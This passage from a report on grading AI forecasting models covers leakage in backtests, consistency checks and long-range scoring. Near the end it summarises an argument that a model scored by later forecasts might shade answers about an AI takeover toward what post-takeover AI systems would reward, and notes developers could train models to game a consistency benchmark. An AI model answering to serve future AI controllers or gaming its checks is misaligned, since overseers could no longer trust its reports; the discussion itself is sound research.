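Leakage therefore matters most on surprising outcomes, provided that the training data covered them well enough for the model to learn about them. Suppose the health ministry's backtest includes an outbreak to which a model without leakage would have given a 5% chance. A small leak, with w = 0.3, raises the forecast to 33.5%. Nobody would suspect leakage from that forecast, but the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.44. In a backtest of 100 questions, this one leak improves the average score by 0.0046, about the size of the gap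 between the top two systems on BTF-3.

The share of questions with a leak is a poor measure of how much leakage distorts the results, because the effect depends on which questions leak. Leaks on 2% of questions could distort a ranking if those questions had surprising outcomes, but could hardly affect it if every forecaster found them easy.

The formula assumes that leaked information always helps. But training data can also contain false reports and confident predictions that turned out wrong, which could make a forecast less accurate. Zhang and Stadie's two proposed methods for measuring leakage don't depend on the formula, and they measure the net effect of helpful and misleading information.

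### Two ways to measure the inflation

One method is to look for a sudden change in accuracy at the training cutoff. A model's background knowledge should fade gradually, while its access to outcomes stops at the cutoff. If the honest loss changes smoothly through that date, any jump in the observed loss must be leakage:

J(x) = (loss just after the cutoff) − (loss just before it) = L(x, 0⁻),

where 0⁻ means immediately before the cutoff. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

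The jump can understate leakage. Some events that resolve shortly after a cutoff are practically settled before it, such as an election with a large lead in the polls, so the model does well on both sides of the cutoff. Developers may also have collected little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff. The jump doesn't measure leakage for older outcomes, which could be greater because people have had longer to write about them. An evaluator could try to estimate the loss without leakage on older questions by extending the post-cutoff trend backwards, but this requires knowing the trend's shape. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, their assumption about the shape failed.

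The other method, difference-in-differences, compares the tested model with a clean model, one that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.22 on questions from after it, while the clean model scores 0.20 and 0.23 on the same questions. The tested model got worse by 0.07 and the clean one by 0.03, so the estimated inflation is the difference, 0.04. Adding this to the tested model's pre-cutoff score gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.19.

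The clean model doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, but without leakage their scores would have to change by the same amount. If the clean model is too weak to benefit much from recent background knowledge, its score will hardly change, and evaluators will mistake the effect of the tested model's newer knowledge for leakage. This problem is hard to avoid because a model that is clean on questions from before the tested model's cutoff usually needs an earlier cutoff itself, so its background knowledge will be older for every question. Evaluators can check whether the two scores move in parallel only on questions from after both cutoffs, since one model may be contaminated on the earlier ones.

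Zhang and Stadie also considered asking each question in several wordings and averaging the answers. For a well-calibrated honest forecaster, the average forecast shouldn't predict its own error. A partly leaked forecast leans towards the outcome but not far enough, so high forecasts tend to be too low and low ones too high. This produces a positive covariance between the forecast P and the remaining error:

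Cov(P, Y − P) = w(1 − w) × E[c(1 − c)],

where c is the crowd's forecast, which stands in for the honest one.

The covariance can detect leakage but not measure it. It is the same for w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, but the inflation is 36% of the honest loss at w = 0.2 and 96% at w = 0.8. A model that remembers every outcome perfectly has no remaining errors, so its covariance is zero, the same as for a model with no leakage. Overconfidence can also hide a leak by pushing the covariance below zero, so the forecasts need recalibrating first. On deployed models, the recalibration was too unstable to pass the test that Zhang and Stadie had set in advance.

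### Planting leaks on purpose

Nobody knows how much leakage a commercial model has, so Zhang and Stadie deliberately introduced leakage into an openly available model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. They trained two copies on about 95 million tokens of ordinary text mixed with news-style documents about forecast questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes. For the other copy, the researchers removed the outcomes but kept the topic, source and length the same, so that both copies gained the same background knowledge but only the first could learn the answers.

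The experiment covered 988 questions about which the original model was uncertain or wrong. For each question, the researchers randomly chose to add 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. With no documents, the difference between the two copies' Brier scores was only −0.003, which is consistent with no effect. One document gave the leaked copy an advantage of about 0.01, which grew to about 0.04 with 16 documents and 0.063 with 64. Background knowledge also helped, since the copy without outcomes beat the original model by 0.036 on the questions with added documents.

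Because the doses were random, this is strong evidence that the stated outcomes caused the inflation. But it comes from one small model, and from extra training at the end rather than leaks scattered through the original training data. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models whose developers had inserted test questions and answers during the main stage of training. Inserting 16 copies raised accuracy on those questions by about 21 percentage points, and inserting 256 raised it by about 40. Hubble used ordinary multiple-choice tests, so it supports the link between exposure and inflation but can't separate the effect of leakage from that of recency.

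The planted leaks also made it possible to test the formula b₀ × w(2 − w). The table shows the leaked copy's advantage with 64 documents when the questions are sorted into thirds in two ways.

| How the questions were sorted | | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy's error | Observed | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.112 |
| | Predicted | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.185 |
| Crowd's uncertainty before the outcome | Observed | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.053 |
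| | Predicted | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.127 |

The leaked copy gained most on the questions that the clean copy got badly wrong, as the formula predicts, but it gained much less than predicted. Sorting questions by the clean copy's error also makes the gain likely to rise somewhat with that error, because the leaked copy has more room to do better on questions where the clean copy was merely unlucky. Sorting by the crowd's uncertainty avoids this problem, and the gain does not rise with that uncertainty.

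Zhang and Stadie think the second sorting supports their conclusion, since the lower two thirds are close to the predictions. But it also suggests that the model absorbed less of the answer on hard questions, so multiplying a typical w by a large honest loss will overstate the inflation there. Leakage still can't inflate scores much on easy questions, because there is hardly any loss to remove, but its effect on the hardest questions is less certain.

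The planted leaks also showed that the jump at the cutoff can overstate inflation, because it includes any worsening the leak causes in later scores. The method correctly found a jump in the leaked copy at the end of the period covered by the documents, and no significant jump in the clean copy. But the jump was 0.052, about twice the average inflation of 0.024 on the questions from before that date. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the outcomes in the documents were "no", so the leaked copy learned to answer "no" more often. This barely affected its score on the earlier questions, most of which resolved "no", but worsened its score by 0.028 on the later ones, where "yes" was more common.

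### What the tests found in deployed models

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in four leading models' scores at their cutoffs by comparing them with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoffs are in January 2026. Those two may have memorized some of the same outcomes, but their scores shouldn't jump at the other models' cutoffs. A positive number in the table points to leakage. The last column gives the smallest true jump that the test would detect about 80% of the time.

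| Model | Training cutoff | Jump at the cutoff | Smallest jump it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is statistically significant. But the planted leaks caused a jump of 0.052, and this test would probably have missed a jump of that size for the first three models. The test's limits are also 10 to 20 times the differences between the best forecasting agents. These results make very large leaks near the cutoffs less likely, but they don't show that any of the models is free of leaks.

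A second comparison covered Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3, with GPT-5 as the clean model. All five did better on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones, by 0.006 to 0.060. Subtracting GPT-5's change over the same period left none of them with a significant positive gap and reduced the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.060 to 0.020. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison instead, the Qwen3.5 estimate was 0.055.

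This test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. Qwen3.5's developers give its cutoff only as 2026, so its training data may include outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If those outcomes helped it equally in both periods, the comparison would show no difference.

GPT-5.5 was the exception. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before questions resolved, so they can't contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with the archived forecasts of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124. When the researchers balanced how far ahead the archived forecasts looked, the drop was 0.108.

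The smaller figure of 0.034 in the table doesn't necessarily contradict this. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 could have learned the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, and subtracting their scores would then have removed some of the leakage. The archived forecasts are a cleaner comparison.

The result depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. At dates that weren't GPT-5.5's cutoff, the same method produced jumps of up to 0.048. A check on DeepSeek-V3.1 also found two significant jumps at dates that weren't its cutoff, one in each direction, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the confidence intervals suggest. The 0.078 jump is larger than any of these false alarms and occurs at the cutoff, which makes leakage a plausible explanation. Zhang and Stadie call it a "contamination footprint" and make no accusation against OpenAI. Adding 0.078 to GPT-5.5's Brier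 score on a whole backtest would be unjustified, because the estimate covers only the 90 days on either side of the cutoff and may include side effects like the ones in the planted experiment.

The same approach worked on older models with known contamination. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, GPT-4o's success rate fell 9.0 percentage points more than expected at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more. Neither had a significant jump at other models' cutoffs. The method was less reliable with newer models. GPT-5 had a significant jump of 11.9 points in the wrong direction, apparently because the comparison models improved more than it did on the later problems. A poor choice of comparison model can therefore produce a statistically significant jump.

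### Measuring how much a model remembers

Another approach is to check whether a model forecasts unusually well on the particular events it remembers. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B, which has a December 2023 cutoff. They gave it only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured memory strength as the combined probability of "up" and "down".

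For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the model assigned a 99.99% probability to "up". The company had just announced a large government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose about 318%. Memory strength averaged 0.41 across all company dates from 2012 to 2023, but never exceeded 0.0001 in 2024, after the cutoff.

The researchers then had the model read 91,357 news headlines and classify each as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They fitted an equation of the form

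return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × memory + β₃ × (forecast × memory).

A positive β₃ means forecasts predict returns better where memory is stronger. With memory at zero, a forecast one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher. With memory at its maximum, the difference was 0.30 points. A similar test, in which the model used company earnings calls to predict investment spending, also gave a positive β₃, but it was only just significant.

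In Gao and colleagues' mathematical model for this test, the expected squared error is proportional to (1 − γL)², where L is memory strength and γ is the AI's tendency to use its memories in forecasts. So γL plays the same role as w in the formula for leaked questions. The test can show that γ is above zero but doesn't estimate it, so it can't produce an adjusted score.

The test compares events the model remembers well with events it remembers poorly, instead of periods before and after the cutoff, so a general loss of recent knowledge can't explain the result. But a model remembers heavily reported companies and dramatic days better, and it may also have more legitimate background knowledge about those companies. Dramatic days also have larger price movements, so even a forecast that uses no leaked information might seem more powerful on them. The theory behind the test assumes that the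 size of unpredictable price movements doesn't depend on memory strength, which is doubtful because average memory strength peaked during the pandemic turmoil of 2020.

Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis on events after the cutoff as a placebo test. If fame rather than memory had caused the original result, some of it should remain. β₃ was no longer significant for either share prices or investment. However, memory strength was close to zero for all these events, so it varied too little for the analysis to estimate its effect well. The drop in memory strength is good evidence that the measure detects exposure during training, but the loss of significance is much weaker evidence against the fame explanation.

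A recall question doesn't measure only memory. In the investment data, the tiny remaining differences between the probabilities of "up" and "down" significantly predicted spending after the cutoff, which the model couldn't have memorized. This analysis controlled for industry but not for each company, so the differences may reflect lasting features of the companies.

In the headline data, a simple comparison across the cutoff could also have been misleading. The model's forecasts were about twice as strongly related to returns in 2024 as in 2012 to 2023, so an evaluator looking for a drop after the cutoff would have found an improvement and might have concluded that the earlier results were free of leakage.

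### Another look at telling models to forget

Recency also complicates the evidence that models can't ignore what they know, because Li and colleagues measured the gap between older questions from before the cutoff and newer ones from after it.

Even if the model had followed the instruction perfectly, it would probably have done better on the older questions, so the gap wouldn't necessarily have fallen to zero. The older questions resolved within about 15 months of the as-of date in January 2023, while the newer ones resolved at least two years after it, and knowledge from 2022 is more useful for a question about 2023 than for one about 2025.

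The newer questions could still have been harder for the models, even though Metaculus users scored similarly on both sets. Those users could follow the news at the time, but the models had no news from after their cutoffs.

The timing of the jumps in GPT-5.1's and DeepSeek-V3.2's scores also doesn't show whether leakage or recency caused them, because both depend on each model's cutoff. The size of the jumps, about 0.13 and 0.17, is more informative. On questions that couldn't have leaked, Zhang and Stadie found gaps of at most 0.061, over periods much longer than the three months that Li and colleagues averaged over. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and scoring methods, but recency alone seems unlikely to explain jumps two or three times as large.

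The comparison between the two models is more reliable. Outcomes of questions from the last quarter of 2024 could have leaked only to DeepSeek, and outcomes of later questions could not have leaked to either model. DeepSeek's score was about 0.09 worse on the later questions and GPT-5.1's was less than 0.01 worse, which gives a difference-in-differences estimate of just under 0.09.

Li and colleagues argue that this comparison controls for recency because both models answered the same questions at the same distance from resolution. But only DeepSeek's training data ran through the period of the questions, so some of the 0.09 difference could come from legitimate background knowledge rather than leakage. GPT-5.1's score barely changed on questions further past its training cutoff, which suggests that the benefit of recent training data fades slowly, although the loss could be steepest in the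 first few weeks. Leakage is still the better explanation for most of the difference, though the estimate has no confidence interval.

Recency can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash cited later parliamentary votes in its answer about NATO. This case shows that the instruction can fail, but not how often or by how much.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap, but this finding is the hardest to interpret because nobody knows how much of the gap was due to leakage. If the original gap was 0.13 and 0.04 of it was due to recency, the instruction would have removed about 0.06 of the 0.09 due to leakage, or roughly two thirds rather than 48%. The remaining 0.03 would still be several times the difference between leading forecasting agents.

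## What can be graded at horizons of years

The leakage studies all concern forecasts made weeks or months ahead. Removing every leak wouldn't be enough to evaluate forecasts on the health ministry's ten-year question, because a current model's training data already covers most of the past ten years.

### The longest clean backtest

In a clean backtest, the as-of date can't be earlier than the model's training cutoff C, and the question must have resolved by the day of the test, T. The horizon h is the time from the as-of date to the resolution, so

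h ≤ T − C.

A backtest can't cover a longer period than the time since the model's training cutoff. A ten-year test held in October 2026 would need a model whose training data ended by October 2016. Researchers didn't publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017. As FutureSearch puts it, a current model asked to forecast the past decade would be remembering it.

Each day of waiting extends the limit by a day, but the model also gets older. A clean ten-year backtest of a model with a cutoff this month would first be possible in October 2036, about two months before the ministry's question resolves.

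The as-of date must fall between the cutoff C and T − h, so horizons close to the limit leave hardly any choice of date. If the cutoff is 12 months old, a six-month forecast can start on any day in a six-month window, but an 11-month forecast has to start within a single month. The longest-range questions therefore cover nearly the same period, and their answers are likely to depend on the same events.

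Models trained only on old text allow tests at longer horizons, though they are far less capable. A series of these models with yearly cutoffs starting at the end of 1999 also allows only two ten-year tests that don't overlap, 2000 to 2009 and 2010 to 2019. Starting a new test every year would give 17 tests, but neighbouring tests would share nine of their ten years.

Asking more questions about the same decade helps less than it seems to. Suppose two forecasters' scores differ on each question by an amount with variance s², and the differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average difference over n questions is

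s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n,

so n related questions provide as much evidence as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] unrelated ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 questions are worth about 20, and no number of questions can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is also 20. Even telling a constant 30% forecast from a constant 10% one takes around 84 unrelated questions, so at that correlation a single decade could never provide enough evidence.

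### A benchmark that resolves in 2028

Consistency checks work at any horizon because they don't require outcomes. An evaluator can ask a model for forecasts about 2036 or 2126 and calculate its consistency violations the same day.

Paleka and colleagues built a set of long-range checks in 2024. They had a language model write 900 questions, such as whether Switzerland would hold a referendum on joining the European Union before January 1, 2028. They told the model to write as of October 1, 2024, so that it wouldn't ask about things that had already happened. They then turned the questions into 3,000 sets of related questions, 300 for each of their ten checks, and tested one forecaster on them, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with written-out reasoning. The table gives its results on the arbitrage metric.

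| Check | Average violation | Sets failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.042 | 66% |
| CondCond | 0.044 | 65% |
| But | 0.050 | 58% |
| Negation | 0.033 | 49% |
| AndOr | 0.034 | 46% |
| Paraphrase | 0.014 | 37% |
| Or | 0.016 | 36% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.031 | 35% |
| And | 0.020 | 23% |
| Consequence | 0.003 | 7% |

GPT-4o's average violation on Negation was not far below 0.041, the violation of a model that gives 60% to both an event and its opposite. It failed most often on Cond and CondCond, the two checks that tracked accuracy best on short-range questions. If they also track accuracy on questions three years ahead, GPT-4o was a poor long-range forecaster. No one can check whether they do until the benchmark's questions resolve.

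Unlike with ordinary tests, a model that accidentally trains on these questions can't learn the answers, because they don't exist yet. But a developer could train a model to give consistent answers on these 3,000 sets specifically. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some of the questions secret in a future version.

The benchmark is also becoming less of a long-range test. The model wrote the questions 39 months before January 2028, and a new model is answering them 15 months before that date. The answers to some may already be certain. One question is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row before 2028, and a single weak year since 2024 could settle it.

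In 2028, the benchmark could provide the first direct evidence of how consistency relates to accuracy over several years. Paleka and colleagues ran only one forecaster on it, but anyone can still download some models from 2024, including the Llama 3.1 series, and ask them the same questions without web access. Evaluators could check whether the models that contradicted themselves least in their answers about 2028 were also the most accurate. Those models would be about four years old by then, so the result would be only indirect evidence about newer models.

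### The case for trusting consistency over decades

The link between consistency and accuracy in AI forecasters has been measured on questions that resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues used outcomes from May to August 2024, and FutureSearch's questions resolve within weeks or months. Paleka and colleagues hypothesize that the link also holds at longer horizons.

The correlation between inconsistency and error could easily weaken at longer horizons. Suppose forecasters' Brier scores differ for two unrelated reasons. Some forecasters contradict themselves more than others, which spreads the scores by a standard deviation of a, and some understand the world better than others, which spreads them by b. The correlation is then a/√(a² + b²), which is 0.71 if a and b are equal and 0.32 if b is three times as large as a. Forecasters can disagree much more about the next thirty years than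 about the next thirty days, so b probably grows with the horizon. The spread from inconsistency may grow too, and nobody has measured which grows faster.

FutureSearch argues that its consistency measure needs only a set of related questions, so it should work as well for 30-year forecasts as for 30-day ones. To the objection that forecasts can be consistent and wrong, it replies that each forecast would have to be defensible by itself while all of them erred in a coordinated direction, and that producing such a set takes effort. FutureSearch wouldn't trust any single number over a decade, but it considers consistency the best signal available today for horizons too long to grade during development.

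A single mistaken assumption can make a forecaster's errors consistent with each other, even if the forecaster makes no effort to align them. For example, one forecaster might assume that a pandemic has a 3.5% chance of starting in any year, while another assumes 1%.

| Horizon | Assuming 3.5% a year | Assuming 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| One year | 3.5% | 1% |
| Ten years | 30% | 10% |
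| Thirty years | 66% | 26% |

Both columns are coherent, and so would be any forecasts of deaths, vaccine sales or hospital admissions that followed from them, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal a mistake in either. If 3.5% is right, the expected Brier score of a forecaster who assumes 1% is worse by less than 0.00001 on each monthly question and by about 0.04 on the ten-year one, so short-range scores would hardly reveal the mistake.

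FutureSearch's argument relies on each forecast being reasonable on its own. People have learned from thousands of outcomes what a reasonable 30-day forecast looks like, but they have no comparable experience with 30-year forecasts, so serious analysts can defend a much wider range of numbers. Models trained on much the same text may also share a mistaken assumption. Their forecasts would then agree, and a reviewing model with the same assumption would not correct it.

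### What happened to people's 25-year forecasts

The ministry could instead choose the forecaster with the best record on short-range questions and trust it on long-range ones. This works only if forecasters who are good at short-range questions are also good at long-range ones. AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked this, but some human forecasts are old enough to check.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He searched for existing studies and commissioned a new one, but found it difficult to learn much of value from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Others are precise, but the statistics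 needed to check them are missing or contradictory. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and most studies had no simple baseline to show whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

The best evidence Muehlhauser found about skill at longer range covers only about a year. Open Philanthropy published his review with a chart from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting research that identified the first superforecasters. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate as at 125 days. Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so the 375-day result probably rests on relatively few questions.

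A much longer test became possible in 2022, when 25-year forecasts made in 1997 came due. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a nuclear test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

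The table shows average Brier scores. The baseline always forecasts the share of events that happened over each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Horizon | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
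| | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear experts kept their advantage at every horizon. On average, they gave countries that went nuclear within 25 years a 72% chance of doing so, while the other forecasters gave them 52%. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. Experts on borders, another slow-moving subject, had no advantage at any horizon, and errors on that subject grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on the nuclear questions.

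The nuclear result is weaker evidence of 25-year foresight than it looks. All the successes involve India, Pakistan or North Korea. The forecast periods also overlap, so anyone in 1997 who expected Pakistan to test a nuclear weapon, as it did in 1998, got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years. Of the five nuclear events across the two groups' 25-year questions, only one, North Korea's 2006 test for the 1988 group, happened more than ten years after the forecast. A better test of long-range skill would score only what happened in years 11 to 25. On the border questions, where about four of the nine events came that late, the average error doubled between the 10-year and 25-year forecasts.

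Tetlock and colleagues also compared coherence with accuracy, the nearest thing to a 25-year test of consistency checks. If an event's risk is constant and its probability in the first five years is f, its probability within 25 years is 1 − (1 − f)⁵. A forecaster who gives 20% for five years should then give 36% for ten and 67% for 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their forecasts for longer periods too little. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula and were also the more accurate group, so the researchers concluded that coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

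This evidence is weak. In the researchers' regression, expertise on a subject didn't significantly predict how closely people followed the formula. The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, while the laws of probability require only that the forecast never fall as the deadline gets later. A forecaster who expected a danger to pass could therefore be right to depart from the formula.

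The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show that a good record on shorter questions may help little with a longer one. The nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the experts scored better. But the two sets of forecasts were nearly the same for longer periods. The experts gave 29% within 50 years and 40% within 100, and the others gave 30% and 42%, so knowing who had done better so far gave no reason to raise or lower the estimate for the century.

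A war before 2007 would have reversed the scores, to 0.85 for the experts and 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether the true risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or the risk was far smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a war is about 28%, so the absence of a war is only modest evidence against that figure.

### Scoring against a better forecast

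If the outcome is years away, an evaluator can compare a forecast f with another forecast q that is likely to be better, such as a later one made with more information. Suppose q is perfectly calibrated and takes into account everything the first forecaster knew. The expected Brier score then splits into two parts:

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)],

where Y is the outcome. The last term is the same for every forecaster, so the one whose forecasts have the smallest average squared distance from q also has the best expected Brier score. The distance is also less noisy than the real score, because it leaves out the luck of a single outcome.

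A modest error in the comparison forecast, q, can reverse the ranking. The ministry's model gives 30% and its adviser gives 10%. If the true probability is 15%, the adviser is closer, but the model gets the better score if q is 25%. Collecting more questions with the same bias would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

ForecastBench's provisional scores on market questions already use this approach, with the latest crowd estimate as q. The approach works best on short-range questions. Over ten years, a market price may not reflect what traders believe, because they have to lock up their money. If they can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today. To a trader who sees a 30% chance of a pandemic, a "yes" ticket is worth 20 cents and a "no" ticket 47 cents. If the two prices must add up to a dollar, that trader has no reason to buy either ticket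 while the "yes" price is between 20 and 53 cents. Paying interest on deposits would reduce the problem, but most of the ministry's questions have no market at all.

Reciprocal scoring uses a second group of skilled forecasters in place of a market. The organisers reward members of each group for predicting the other group's median forecast. If each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, a forecaster's best prediction of that median is often their own honest estimate. The organisers can score everyone within days.

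The method can reward forecasters for hiding what only they know. An adviser who has seen unpublished laboratory results might believe 40% but expect the other group to say 15%, and would score better by saying 15%. Everyone could also settle on a figure from a famous report because they expect others to do so. Agreement is even easier to reach with AI forecasters, since two copies of one model would tend to agree whether or not they were right.

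### A chain of forecasts

Developers can score a model's forecasts against its own later ones, as Arun proposes in *Recursive forecasting* on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The proposal is for models that pursue only rewards they receive soon after answering. If developers can check only forecasts that resolve within a month, they may have to reward longer-range ones for seeming well argued. A model could then learn to write impressive arguments about distant events even if it could forecast them accurately.

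Arun gives the example of an election on November 7. In August, the model predicts its September forecast; in September, its October forecast; and in October, the result. Developers score each answer a month later. If the model expects its later forecasts to aim for accuracy, its best August answer is its honest estimate of the result.

An error that affects every step accumulates. Suppose the candidate's true chance stays at 50%, but the model is biased toward optimistic answers. It chooses its answer p to maximize −(p − q)² + kp, where q is its honest prediction of the next answer and k is the strength of its optimism. The maximum is at p = q + k/2, so with k = 0.1 the model adds five percentage points at each step.

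| Date of forecast | What it predicts | Forecast | Gap from the next forecast | Gap from the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 7 | The result | 55% | None follows | 5 points |
| September 7 | The October forecast | 60% | 5 points | 10 points |
| August 7 | The September forecast | 65% | 5 points | 15 points |

The August forecast differs from September's by only five points, a squared error of 0.0025. It differs from the true chance by 15 points, which makes the squared error 0.0225, nine times as large. Over ten yearly steps, a bias of two points per step would add up to 20 points.

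Arun notes that the bias grows linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under a logarithmic score. For a rare event, the logarithmic score makes the model divide its honest prediction by about 1 − k. With k = 0.2, the prediction for an event with a true chance of 1% rises to roughly 1.2% after one step, 1.6% after two and 1.9% after three.

Some errors don't accumulate. If the model isn't good enough to forecast the election, Arun argues, that limitation adds error to the chain only once. Training should also correct a bias that recurs at every step, because each forecast would miss the next one in the same direction. In the example, the forecasts fall from 65% to 60% to 55%, a predictable drift that a martingale test is designed to find. But scoring forecasts against later forecasts can't correct a mistake they all share. For the ministry's question, a chain of yearly forecasts would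 have nine scored against other forecasts and only one scored against the outcome, in 2036.

Arun's main worry is who will control the later score. If developers ask whether AI systems will seize control from people, a model that predicts a takeover may also predict that the AI systems will then assign its reward, and so give whatever answer they would prefer. Asking about events just before a takeover doesn't solve the problem, because the last forecaster in the chain could still be optimizing for rewards assigned afterwards. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any takeover.

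Ordinary buyers face a milder version of this risk. If the ministry scores a company's model against next year's model from the same company, the company controls both the forecast and the standard. It could raise the old model's score by training the new one to agree with it.

The forecast can also change the outcome. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will remain cautious. The model predicts that they will speed up, each company speeds up in response, and the forecast comes true. The model must also predict that developers will score it later, or it will go back to giving answers that look good today. Arun reports no experiments, so it remains unknown whether real models would respond to these incentives as Arun argues.

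### An election, a drug trial and a climate policy

How much these methods can establish depends on the horizon and the number of similar events. The table compares three forecasts made in October 2026.

| Method | Election next month | Drug trial reporting in 2030 | Climate policy to 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | Measures accuracy within weeks | Measures the accuracy of a model that is four years old | Produces no result before 2056 |
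| Clean backtest | Measures accuracy on recent elections | Needs a cutoff of October 2022 or earlier | Needs a cutoff of October 1996 or earlier |
| Consistency check | Finds contradictions | Finds contradictions | Finds contradictions |
| Later forecast or market price | Adds little, since the result is so near | Useful if new trial data arrives | Mostly measures agreement with current opinion |

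For the election, an evaluator can backtest a model with a May cutoff by having it forecast each election held from June to September a month before the vote. This measures how well the model usually forecasts elections a month ahead. It can't establish that 70% is the right probability for one candidate, and the model's usual performance might still not carry over to a country with unusual politics or poor polling. A consistency check would mainly help catch obvious faults before the vote.

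The drug trial is harder, but hundreds of similar trials report every year and most don't depend on one another, so a live test begun now could produce a reliable four-year record by 2030. Until then, researchers can backtest a current model on trials that reported in the past few months. Much of the evidence about those drugs already existed on the as-of date, so a good score wouldn't show that the model can forecast results for a drug whose main trial has barely started.

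Consistency checks can at least test how the model combines the stages of the drug's development. If the model gives a 60% chance that the trial succeeds and a 90% chance of approval after a success, it should give a 54% chance of both. A match shows that the model multiplied correctly, but not whether the drug will work.

The climate policy has a long horizon and few similar cases. A government that adopts a carbon tax will see emissions in 2056 with the tax but never what they would have been without it, so the forecast for emissions without the tax can't resolve. Most of the model's answers about temperatures, sea levels and crop yields will also depend on how much warming it predicts from a given amount of carbon dioxide. If that figure is too low, the answers can be fully consistent with one another and still understate the damage.

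Parts of the forecast can be checked much sooner, such as next year's emissions or the cost of solar panels in 2030. Some slow-moving quantities are also fairly predictable over decades. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so the forecast overstated the rise by roughly a quarter. But the concentration depends on all countries' emissions, and a forecaster could predict it well by extending a trend. The government needs to know how much its own tax would change that trend, and a good record at extending trends is little evidence that a forecaster can predict this.
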